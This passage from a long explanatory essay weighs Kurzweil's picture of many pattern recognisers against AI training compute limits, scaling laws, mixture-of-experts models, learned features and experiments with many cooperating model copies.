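3. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such steps. At four million tokens per batch, the network can see about 9 × 10^15 tokens.
4. A common rule for using compute efficiently is 20 tokens per weight, which gives a network of about 4.4 × 10^14 weights.
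5. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, or roughly 2 × 10^31 operations in all.

In their full model, the limit is about 10^31 operations, 20,000 times the roughly 5 × 10^26 used in the largest training run known to Epoch AI, that of xAI's Grok 4. A network trained at that limit would have over four times as many weights as the brain has connections between neurons, which one of Kurzweil's estimates puts at 10^14, though a weight and a connection are not equivalent.

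Efficiency would fall long before that. With ordinary links between machines, H100-generation chips would begin to spend much of their time waiting for data in training runs above about 10^28 operations, only 20 times Grok 4's. Faster links that were already available would raise this threshold to about 10^30. Racks of 72 closely linked chips have since become common, and by the study's reasoning they should also raise the threshold, although nobody has trained a model large enough to test this.

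The estimates are rough because the compute limit depends on the square of several assumed values. Cutting the 9 microseconds by a factor of ten would raise the limit a hundredfold, as would a batch ten times larger. Wider networks with fewer layers would also raise the limit, if they learned equally well. The calculation also assumes, as the paper states, that future systems will resemble today's.

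### Training across distant sites

Signal delay between sites matters little when a training step takes seconds. The main difficulty is the amount of data they must exchange. If two sites each hold a trillion-weight network and average their gradients, each must receive about two terabytes per step. That takes 16 seconds over a one-terabit-per-second link, and 0.16 seconds over a hundred such links.

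Sites can also exchange results less often. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method called DiLoCo. Each group of chips trains its own version of the network for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. With eight groups, DiLoCo matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with ten billion weights on machines across three continents. That run used about 6 × 10^22 operations, by the rule of six operations per weight per token. This is roughly 8,000 times fewer than Grok 4 used, so the run is weak evidence about the largest models.

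These methods let one run draw on the power of several sites, which eases the most pressing constraint on its size. They do less to ease the 10^31 limit, because each site still has to work through the layers in order. They could raise that limit if they made larger batches useful. Zachary Charles and colleagues reported in 2025 that DiLoCo works best with larger batches than ordinary training does, but they too tested models far smaller than the leading ones.

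### Failures

Chips also break. If failures are independent and one chip interrupts a run on average once every M hours, N chips interrupt it once every M/N hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on up to 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, or one about every three hours. At that rate, a single chip would interrupt a run about once every 5.8 years. Meta traced 78 per cent of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

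At the same rate, a run on a million chips would be interrupted every three minutes. If each interruption stopped the whole run and restarting took ten minutes, only about 4 per cent of restarts would finish before the next failure, and the run would make almost no progress.

Meta lost less than 10 per cent of its time because its software regularly saved the state of the network and handled nearly all restarts automatically. On a million chips, developers would have to let the run continue without the failed part. They can do this by splitting the work by data, so that the remaining groups can finish the step with a slightly smaller batch while engineers replace the broken machine. Failures therefore make a large run more expensive and its software more complicated, but they do not set a maximum size.

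Meta also found that tens of thousands of chips could start or stop drawing power at the same moment, for example when they all waited for a message. The data centre's demand then suddenly rose or fell by tens of megawatts, which strained the grid.

### How many copies can one data centre run?

Separate copies of a finished model avoid most of these problems. They do not average gradients, and if a rack fails, only the copies on that rack stop. They can also run at sites with no fast connection between them.

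Each extra copy also needs few extra resources, up to a point. Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes. To produce one token, the rack has to read the weights from memory, which takes about 0.87 milliseconds. The same reading serves every copy on the rack, and each copy adds only the text it is working on, its context, which takes up about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens. In this idealised model, 870 copies together produce about 580 times as much text as one, a parallel exponent λ of 0.94. Beyond 870, the arithmetic units are fully busy and more copies only make each one slower.

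Real racks fall short of the ideal, so Epoch adjusted its model to match 111 measured runs. It then estimated the output of all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. From those totals, we can work out how many copies one large data centre could run at once, on these assumptions:

- The site's computers draw 1,000 megawatts, about as much as New Carlisle's, but it uses GB200 and GB300 chips throughout.
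- Each chip accounts for 2 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment in the rack. That gives 500,000 chips.
- Every copy runs Kimi K2.6 and produces 35 tokens per second, roughly the slowest speed that users accept.
- The whole site runs copies, with none of it set aside for training or repairs.

| Input per request | Output tokens per second per chip | Copies per chip | Copies at the site |
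|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 5,900 | 168 | 84 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 1,800 | 50 | 25 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 147 | 4.2 | 2.1 million |

The middle row is typical of coding agents, and a separate test gives a similar result. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions, with an average input of about 27,000 tokens, and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens per second. At that rate, 500,000 chips would serve about 29 million agents. NVIDIA tuned the system itself, and Artificial Analysis lists different speed targets, so the close agreement with the middle row may be partly luck.

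NVIDIA also reports 61,400 agents per megawatt, but its benchmark counts only the power used by the AI chips and their memory. Leaving out the other processors, networks and cooling roughly doubles the result, so the site would support about half the 61 million agents that the figure seems to imply.

At 25 million copies per gigawatt, a billion copies would need 40 such data centres. A trillion would need 40,000, drawing 40 terawatts, about twice the rate at which humanity now uses energy of all kinds. Kurzweil's "trillions" are therefore out of reach for copies of a large model on current hardware.

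However, efficiency is improving quickly. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims that its next system, Vera Rubin, can produce up to 30 times as much text per megawatt as the GB300, though outside reviewers had not yet confirmed this. Epoch AI expects capacity for a model of fixed size to grow 3.4 times a year. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could run about 170 million copies with 25,000-token inputs, so at that rate a trillion copies would become possible in early 2033.

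That date assumes seven more years of growth at a rate that spending may not sustain. It also assumes that operators keep using a model of today's size, though they may prefer fewer copies of a larger one. Demand is growing even faster, by about ten times a year according to Epoch's rough measures, and Anthropic has already cut users' quotas at busy times.

### A forecast from 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether power, chip production, training data and the delays inside a run would allow the compute used for the largest training runs to keep growing about fourfold a year. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for the 2023 model GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *AI scaling could increase by a factor of 10,000 by 2030*. Power and chip production looked like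 the tightest constraints.

So far the forecast has held up. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives 5 × 10^26 operations by July 2025, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released that month. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, as Epoch had projected. The forecast was also for campuses of one to five gigawatts by 2030, and New Carlisle passed one gigawatt in 2026.

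Later training runs are harder to check, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use. The trend reaches about 3 × 10^27 operations by November 2026, and nobody has confirmed a run of that size. By May, however, there was a site with computing power equivalent to 760,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed, it would perform about 2.4 × 10^27 operations in three months, which is nearly enough for such a run.

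The largest training run would have to grow about threefold a year to get from Grok 4's training compute to 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. The capacity of the largest site has been growing slightly faster than that, so the forecast remains plausible if companies keep building at this pace. However, the forecast was only about what would be feasible, and a company with the hardware may prefer to use it to run copies of trained models.

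### Ceilings and rates of growth

| Constraint | What it limits | Ceiling or rate |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | Size of a site | A rate, with the record doubling every ten months |
| Chip production | Total computing | A rate, with quarterly sales growing 2.5 times a year |
| Memory | Number of copies and the length of their contexts | A rate, set by new factories and better software |
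| Money | All of the above | A rate now, and a ceiling once AI takes a large share of the economy |
| Steps in sequence | Size of one training run | A ceiling near 10^31 operations in three months, with current methods |
| Hardware failures | Efficiency of one training run | Neither, if the run can continue without the failed part |

Only the need to run training steps in sequence comes close to a fixed technical limit, and it restricts the training of a single network, not the number of copies that can run afterwards. Even this limit rises with the square of the time a developer allows, so a training run that lasted a year instead of three months could be 16 times as large.

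## Experiments that enlarge a single network

A training run anywhere near the serial limit makes sense only if bigger networks perform better. AI researchers check this by training networks that differ only in size and comparing them on text outside their training data. These experiments are the closest test of Kurzweil's picture, in which many small recognisers work inside one trained system.

The usual measure is loss. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that did come next, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. Researchers average the loss over many tokens. Some report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model that always split its probability equally among ten tokens, including the correct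 one, would have a perplexity of ten.

### Size, text and compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights. Given plenty of text and training, a network with N weights had a loss close to

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of weights lowered the loss by about 5 per cent, and this trend showed no sign of levelling off as networks grew a millionfold. The arrangement of the weights mattered much less. A network with six wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and about as many weights. For predicting text, the total number of weights seems to matter far more than the number of layers, whereas Kurzweil's hierarchy needs many levels, each built on the one below.

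Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this left large networks trained on too little text. They trained more than 400 networks with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to more than 400 billion tokens. They also adjusted the training schedule to the length of each run, which Kaplan and colleagues had not done. They found that weights and text should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens for each weight.

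To test this, they trained a network called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights, a quarter of Gopher's number, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, over seven points more than Gopher. The gain from extra training text fits Kurzweil's point that even a perfect copy of the neocortex would be useless without an education.

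Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula for the loss of a network with N weights trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The second term is the loss due to limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited text. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain if size and text were infinite.

The values that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart, partly by reading the loss off each point's colour, and fitted the formula again. The original software had stopped before it found the best fit, and rounding the exponent b to 0.28 made the match to the data even worse. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per weight, but the corrected one implies about 20, as did the other two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

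| Fit | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.35 | 2,085 | 0.37 |

Suppose a developer gave Chinchilla a thousand times as many weights but no more text. The corrected fit predicts the following.

| Part of the loss | Chinchilla | With 1,000 times the weights |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.817 | 1.817 |
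| Limited size | 0.081 | 0.007 |
| Limited text | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.97 | 1.90 |

The size term shrinks about elevenfold and the other two terms do not change, so the total loss falls by less than 4 per cent. Nearly all of the loss the developer could still remove now comes from the shortage of text, so adding more weights would barely reduce it.

### What the irreducible loss measures

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, or its inherent unpredictability. For example, a sentence that begins "The winning number was" can continue in many ways, and no reader can know which. Similarly, the lowest possible average loss when predicting fair coin tosses is ln 2, or about 0.69, per toss, however capable the predictor is.

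E is therefore a limit on predicting the next token, not on intelligence. A network that reached it would use everything the preceding text reveals about what comes next. The text includes records of chess games and mathematical proofs, where predicting the next step well can mean finding it. People are far from this limit. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predicted the next token less accurately than even fairly small language models, which were far less capable than people at most other things.

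### Routers and experts

In the networks described so far, every weight takes part in predicting every token. A mixture of experts uses only some of its weights for each token. Its mixture-of-experts layers contain subnetworks called experts. In each of these layers, a small router scores all the experts for the current token, runs the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026), a survey written with AI assistance, points out that an expert learns nothing from tokens it doesn't process, so developers also have to prevent a few experts from receiving most of the tokens.

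In 2022 Aidan Clark and colleagues predicted that the advantage of experts would disappear in very large models. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, blamed that prediction on experiments that had used the same amount of text at every size. They trained more than 100 models with up to 3.7 billion weights and also varied the granularity, G. At G = 16, each ordinary expert becomes 16 small ones and the router picks 16 times as many, so the arithmetic done by experts stays the same. Their fitted law is

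L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147

Under this law, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 operations performs as well as an ordinary network trained with 20 times as many. At 10^25 operations the ratio rises above 40, but that is far more computation than any of the training runs used.

The number in brackets is 20.2 when G is 1 and 18.5 when G is 16, and it cannot fall below 18.1. Splitting the same weights into smaller experts can therefore reduce the size term by at most about 10 per cent, and a sixteenfold split achieves four-fifths of that reduction. Further splitting can make the results worse, as happened in a small network with G at 64, where the router had more weights than the experts it switched on.

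### A million experts

Adding experts helps more than subdividing them. *Mixture of A Million Experts* (He, 2024) replaced one layer in the middle of a network with 1,048,576 experts, each a single artificial neuron. This is probably the closest anyone has come to deliberately building the neocortex as Kurzweil describes it.

Scoring a million experts for every token would be slow, so Xu Owen He gave each expert a key made of two halves, with 1,024 possible first halves and 1,024 possible second halves. The router also makes a query in two halves. It compares each half with the 1,024 matching half-keys, keeps the best 16 from each set, and then ranks only the 256 combinations. This finds the same 16 experts as a full search. Eight of these searches run in parallel, so up to 128 experts work on each token.

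He then changed the total number of experts while keeping the number at work constant.

| Experts in the layer | Perplexity | Fall in loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 23.5 | |
| 65,536 | 22.6 | 0.04 |
| 262,144 | 21.5 | 0.05 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.6 | 0.04 |

Each fourfold increase in the number of experts lowered the loss by about the same amount, so the returns were logarithmic. The network used nearly all of the million experts, so the extra ones were not idle. However, these training runs used about 6 × 10^18 operations, some 80 million times fewer than Grok 4's, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues at larger scales.

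Tiny experts are also slow on real hardware. *MoRE* (2026) compares He's design with one that uses larger experts and the same arithmetic per token. The two reached similar perplexity, but He's took 390 minutes to train and the other took 26, probably because chips have to fetch hundreds of small pieces from scattered places in memory. *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (2026) again tested about a million one-neuron experts, in models of up to 2.9 billion weights, which are still far smaller than the leading systems.

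Companies have instead built models with hundreds of larger experts per layer. The table shows some whose weights anyone can download. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for gpt-oss-20b, *GC-MoE K3* (2026) gives those for Kimi K3, and the rest come from Li. The figures leave out any shared experts, which work on every token.

| Model | Experts per layer | Chosen for each token | Share at work |
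|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral (2023) | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 32 | 4 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 128 | 8 | 6.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 128 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 384 | 8 | 2.1% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 896 | 16 | 1.8% |

Kimi K3 has more than twice as many experts per layer as its predecessor, but the share used for each token has hardly changed. This may be partly because of communication between chips. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) cites reports that the overhead of sending tokens between them stops developers from making large models much sparser.

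Each of Kimi K3's routed experts contains 3,072 units, so one layer has about 2.8 million, more than He's layer had. The router can choose them only in blocks of 3,072, and 2 per cent of them are active on any given token. Sixty such layers would contain about 166 million units, close to the corrected count of 160 million recognisers in a human neocortex. The similarity is a coincidence, because a unit is much simpler than a module of 100 neurons and seldom represents a single pattern.

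### Counting learned features

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, look for the patterns a network recognises. A network can store more patterns than it has units by representing each pattern with a different combination of units, and these combinations can overlap. To separate the patterns, researchers train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the first network's activity from a long list of features, using only a few at a time.

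In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this feature, the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge. The same year, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations.

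Neither figure is a count of all the features in a model, because the researchers choose how many to look for. About 65 per cent of the 34 million features never responded in Anthropic's sample of text. Yet the list was also too short, since Claude could name all the London boroughs but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's own activity with a version rebuilt from features, the model performed as if it had been trained with about a tenth of the compute.

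Longer lists of features capture more of a network's activity. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tests a related tool with 8,192 to 32,768 features and finds that each doubling reduces the unexplained part of the activity by about 11 per cent. At that rate, halving the unexplained part would take about 76 times as many features. Broad features also tend to split into narrower ones as the list grows, so the number of features in a network depends on how finely they are divided.

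A feature resembles Kurzweil's recogniser in some ways. It responds to one kind of pattern, which can be as concrete as a bridge or as abstract as flattery, and later layers build on earlier ones. But a feature is a combination of shared units rather than a separate module, so adding another thousand features would change the rest of the network. In most language models, signals also pass only forward through the layers while the network processes a token, whereas Kurzweil's modules send predictions back down.

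### The cost of halving the error

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, regards the scaling laws as bad news for developers. In a 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that each halving of the error takes a million times as much compute. This matches the law found by Kaplan and colleagues, in which loss falls as C^−0.05, where C is compute. Halving the loss therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

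Ord's figure changes a great deal if we allow for irreducible loss. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, 1.82 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 is irreducible, so no amount of compute could halve the total. The remaining 0.16 is easier to reduce, but halving it still takes about 50 times the compute, divided evenly between weights and text. The serial limit of 10^31 operations is 20,000 times Grok 4's compute, which is enough for only about two and a half such halvings.

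Small falls in loss can still bring large gains in ability. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of about 2.00 and Chinchilla 1.97, yet Chinchilla scored over seven points more on MMLU (the two also differed in a few details of training). Average loss barely reflects such gains because most tokens are either easy or impossible to predict. Suppose a solution to a problem is a thousand tokens long and its correctness depends on one of them. Raising the model's probability for that token from 1 to 90 per cent lowers the average loss by only 0.0045. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes.

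Ord's other evidence is GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI reportedly used ten times as much compute as for GPT-4. He took the muted launch and the early plans to withdraw the model as signs that enlarging networks no longer helped as much as before, but acknowledged that people disputed this. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, answered that those who expected AI progress to stall had still probably been wrong, because companies found other things to scale, such as the time a model spends reasoning before it answers. Ord agreed that this works but said it changes the economics, since the developer pays for a larger training run once and for longer reasoning every time somebody uses the model.

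Progress since then supports Wiblin. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale, so researchers can compare models evaluated on different tests. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Epoch, the rate of increase nearly doubled after April 2024 and has since held at about 14 or 15 points a year.

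This is consistent with Ord's point about cost, because spending on compute also grew enormously over the period. It is also unclear from the index how much of the rise came from larger networks, since companies also improved their data and training methods and rarely publish the size of their leading models. As with Hutter's chess ratings, the steady climb depends partly on the choice of scale, so 14 points may not represent the same gain in ability every year.

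### Running out of text

If the amount of training text has to grow as fast as the network, developers may run out of it. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. For comparison, Alibaba trained its 2025 model Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens.

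By one of the Chinchilla paper's methods, a network with ten trillion weights needs 292 trillion tokens, close to the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens of human text. At 20 tokens per weight, the run of 2 × 10^29 operations that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need about 820 trillion. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as training on new text, so reuse could stretch the stock to the equivalent of about 1,200 trillion tokens. A run at the serial limit would need several times more than that, so human text would probably run out before developers reached that limit.

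Many developers now also train on text generated by other models. The Qwen team used earlier models to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code. But in 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that they lost rare patterns and eventually produced nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the original human text in the training data prevented this collapse. Still, text that a model generates from what it has already learned adds little new information unless something outside the model, such as a test or an expert, filters out the mistakes.

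Reinforcement learning can give a model new information. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed the best human Go players by playing against itself. It could learn this way because the rules of Go determine who has won.

The method also works for language models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training one on problems with checkable answers, without showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The training did not change the number of weights, so the gain did not come from extra recognisers. The method gets around the data limit best in mathematics, programming and games, and much less well in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly.

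### Outside the fitted range

All these forecasts extend a curve beyond the networks it was fitted to. This has worked well over short distances. For example, Chinchilla had four times as many weights as the largest network used to design it, and it performed as Hoffmann and colleagues had hoped.

Longer extrapolations are less reliable. *Skaling* (2026) fits several formulas to part of a set of training runs and tests them on the rest. The Chinchilla formula's errors were roughly three to seven times as large for the runs furthest from the fitted ones as for runs among them. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws would contradict each other at around 10^12 weights, where the loss predicted from compute was lower than they thought possible with the amount of text used. They estimated that this would happen at about 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten. Grok 4 used several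 hundred times that many.

The irreducible loss is especially hard to estimate because no experiment comes close enough to observe it. Krajewski and colleagues put it at 0.47 and Besiroglu and colleagues at 1.82, while the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues leave it out. Differences in text and tokenisation explain some of the gap, but a fit with a lower irreducible loss and a slower decline towards it can also match the same data almost as well. Kurzweil's increase to a trillion recognisers is about 3,300-fold, whereas the largest network that Hoffmann and colleagues used for their fit was about 230 times the size of the smallest.

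The curves also describe loss under one method of training, so they cannot be used to predict the loss at which a network will first manage a particular task, or how much a new method will improve performance. Even a perfect fit to DeepSeek's earlier training runs would not have predicted the jump from 15.6 to 71 per cent, because the jump came from a kind of training that those runs did not include.

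## Experiments that add more copies

A developer can also leave a trained network unchanged and run more copies of it. A second copy adds no knowledge, but it can give a different answer because language models normally choose each token partly at random. The copies can work separately, with a vote or a checker to choose among their answers, or work as a team and exchange messages.

### Votes and checkers

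In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google had the model PaLM solve a set of school mathematics problems 40 times each, and took the most common answer to each problem. Accuracy rose from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024) reported that a vote among 15 copies of a model with 13 billion weights was about as accurate as one copy of a model with 70 billion.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), by Bradley Brown and colleagues, gave language models up to 10,000 tries per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one try solved. On competition mathematics, a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights reached 82.9 per cent coverage after 100 tries and 98.4 per cent after 10,000.

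Without an answer key, there has to be another way to choose among the copies' answers. Choosing by vote or by a second model's scores was hardly more accurate with 10,000 tries than with 100, improving at best from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. The copies had produced a right answer to almost every problem, but these methods failed to select it for more than half of the problems. Some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses, since many of the answers are small whole numbers.

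The same study also used real bugs from open-source projects, where tests can check each fix. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9 per cent of them with one try and 56 per cent with 250 tries. The best single-try system at the time fixed 43 per cent.

In the mathematics experiment, the unsolved share fell from 17.1 to 1.6 per cent as the number of tries rose a hundredfold. It fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of tries, so halving it takes about four times as many. On any single problem, the chance that every try fails falls much faster, by a constant factor with each new try. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained in 2025 that the easy problems are soon solved and those that remain have ever smaller chances of success, so the unsolved share falls more slowly. Some problems may have no chance of being solved at all. In the *Monkeys* study, the small Pythia models solved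 none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 tries.

Later in 2024, Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined what happens when the checker makes mistakes. They used the standard tests for two sets of short programming problems as the checker, then used more thorough tests to find which of the accepted programs worked. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the standard tests, so no number of tries would bring a weak model up to the accuracy that a sufficiently strong one reached with a single try. When they also assumed that a wrong program does some harm, the best number of tries was usually below ten.

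### Do different models make different mistakes?

An operator could try to improve the vote by using models from several companies. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues tested how much this would help by comparing the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question had four options and both models picked one of the three wrong ones at random, their answers would match only a third of the time.

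Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Both results suggest that mixing models will help less as the models improve.

The 60 per cent covers only cases in which both models are wrong, so it is not the ρ of the theory. It may also overstate the problem, because test-makers sometimes mark the wrong option as correct, and two good models that agree on a "wrong" answer may then both be right. Mislabelled questions account for a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve.

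### Teams that talk

Agents that discuss a question could in principle do better than agents that only vote, since one agent can explain why another's answer is wrong. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this with teams of one to 30 agents, mostly copies of Qwen2.5, an open model with seven billion weights. Each agent answered a question alone and then revised its answer twice. In a debate, it saw other agents' answers before each revision. In one comparison it saw only its own previous answer, and in another, answers to unrelated questions.

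When the agents debated, their effective number could not rise above about 1.2 on two multiple-choice tests, or above 1.8 on a test of word problems with awkward numbers. When they could not see each other's answers, 30 agents had an effective number of about six on the word problems, and the number was still growing slowly. If the same curve continued, a million agents would have an effective number of 75 to 95.

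Because those figures fall even when agents agree on the right answer, Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured to what extent the agents were right and wrong on the same questions. By that measure, the word problems had a ceiling in every condition, with or without debate.

Debate corrected more answers than it spoiled. But agents that only rechecked their own work improved by up to 18 percentage points, and debate came within three points of that. Most of the gain that earlier researchers credited to discussion may therefore come from rechecking, which a single copy can do by itself.

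Teams that mixed Qwen, Llama and Ministral models in equal numbers got past the ceiling, but changing how the agents communicated did not help. All these models are small by current standards, and Kim's results suggest that a mixture of the strongest ones would be less varied. Using trials with no more than five agents, the formula predicted results for teams of up to 30 with an average error of at most 12 per cent. Predicting results for a million agents would be a much larger extrapolation.

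Larger teams do worse in some studies. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, put one to eight agents into a group conversation. Every agent ran on the same model but had its own personality, beliefs and field of expertise. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first agent then gave the final answer. With models of seven or eight billion weights, teams generally did worse than one agent. With models about ten times as large, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as agents were added. On logical reasoning, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights was 27 percentage points less accurate with eight agents than with one.

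To test whether longer conversations had overloaded the models, Li and colleagues added filler so that the text was equally long for every team size. Qwen2.5's accuracy in abstract algebra still rose from 60.8 per cent with two agents to 72.5 per cent with four, then fell to 64.7 per cent with eight.

Each of those percentages is based on only 51 answers, because Li and colleagues used 17 questions per subject and ran each trial three times. The rise is six more right answers and the fall is four fewer, and chance could easily produce differences of that size. The pattern across subjects and models is better evidence than any one curve, but it doesn't show that four is the best team size.

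*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* puts the best number of agents near eight, using a different measure. In its experiments, between one and 32 agents built web applications such as an online shop and a library system. Token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents, while total use kept rising. Tokens per agent is a doubtful measure of efficiency, because an agent with nothing to do would also use few tokens. A second design, with specialised roles and a coordinator, produced work of competitive quality with a similar number of tokens, but took longer.

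A few early experiments were much larger. In 2025, Chen Qian and colleagues linked more than a thousand agents, each passing its work only to its neighbours. As the team grew, the quality of the result followed an S-shaped curve, rising faster and faster before levelling off. Limiting which agents read each other's work can evidently keep a large team from being overwhelmed by messages, although the later agents still added little.

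### Dividing a fixed budget

Teams usually use more computation than the single agent they are compared with. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a team of Claude agents beat a single agent by 90 per cent on an internal test of research tasks, and that such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of a team's advantage may therefore come from using more computation.

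*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* removes this advantage by giving every arrangement the same amount of computation. The researchers, from Google and MIT, ran 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose outputs are combined at the end
- centralised teams, in which a coordinator assigns and checks the work
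- decentralised teams, whose members talk directly to one another
- hybrid teams, with both a coordinator and direct conversation

The six tests covered web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, fixing software and using a computer's command line. The table gives some of the results relative to a single agent, so a rise in score from 40 to 60 per cent would count as +50 per cent.

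| Task | Kind of team | Change from a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralised | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Decentralised | +9.2% |
| Planning | Whichever kind did least badly | −39% |
| Planning | Independent | −70% |

A financial question splits naturally into parts that different agents can study, such as revenue, costs and market conditions. In the planning game, every step depends on what the earlier steps made or used up. Dividing that work left each agent with part of the information and a smaller share of the computation.

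Coordination also affected how far mistakes spread. On the study's measure, independent agents multiplied errors by 17.2, while centralised teams, where the coordinator could catch some of them, multiplied errors by 4.4. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent scored above about 45 per cent, because there was less to gain and coordination still added overhead.

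The statistical model behind these patterns explains only 37 per cent of the variation in performance, although it identified the best arrangement in 87 per cent of the cases held back for testing. The fixed computing budget is a more serious limitation for Kurzweil's question. Nine agents had to share the computation that one agent would otherwise have used, so the study compares ways to divide a budget, whereas adding copies in the cloud normally adds computation as well.

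### Models trained to work together

Nearly all these experiments used models that had been trained to work alone. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that messages from other agents used to disrupt the reasoning of the company's models. OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages, and encourages them to reach goals together. Brown said this training was very difficult, and did not explain in detail what had made it work.

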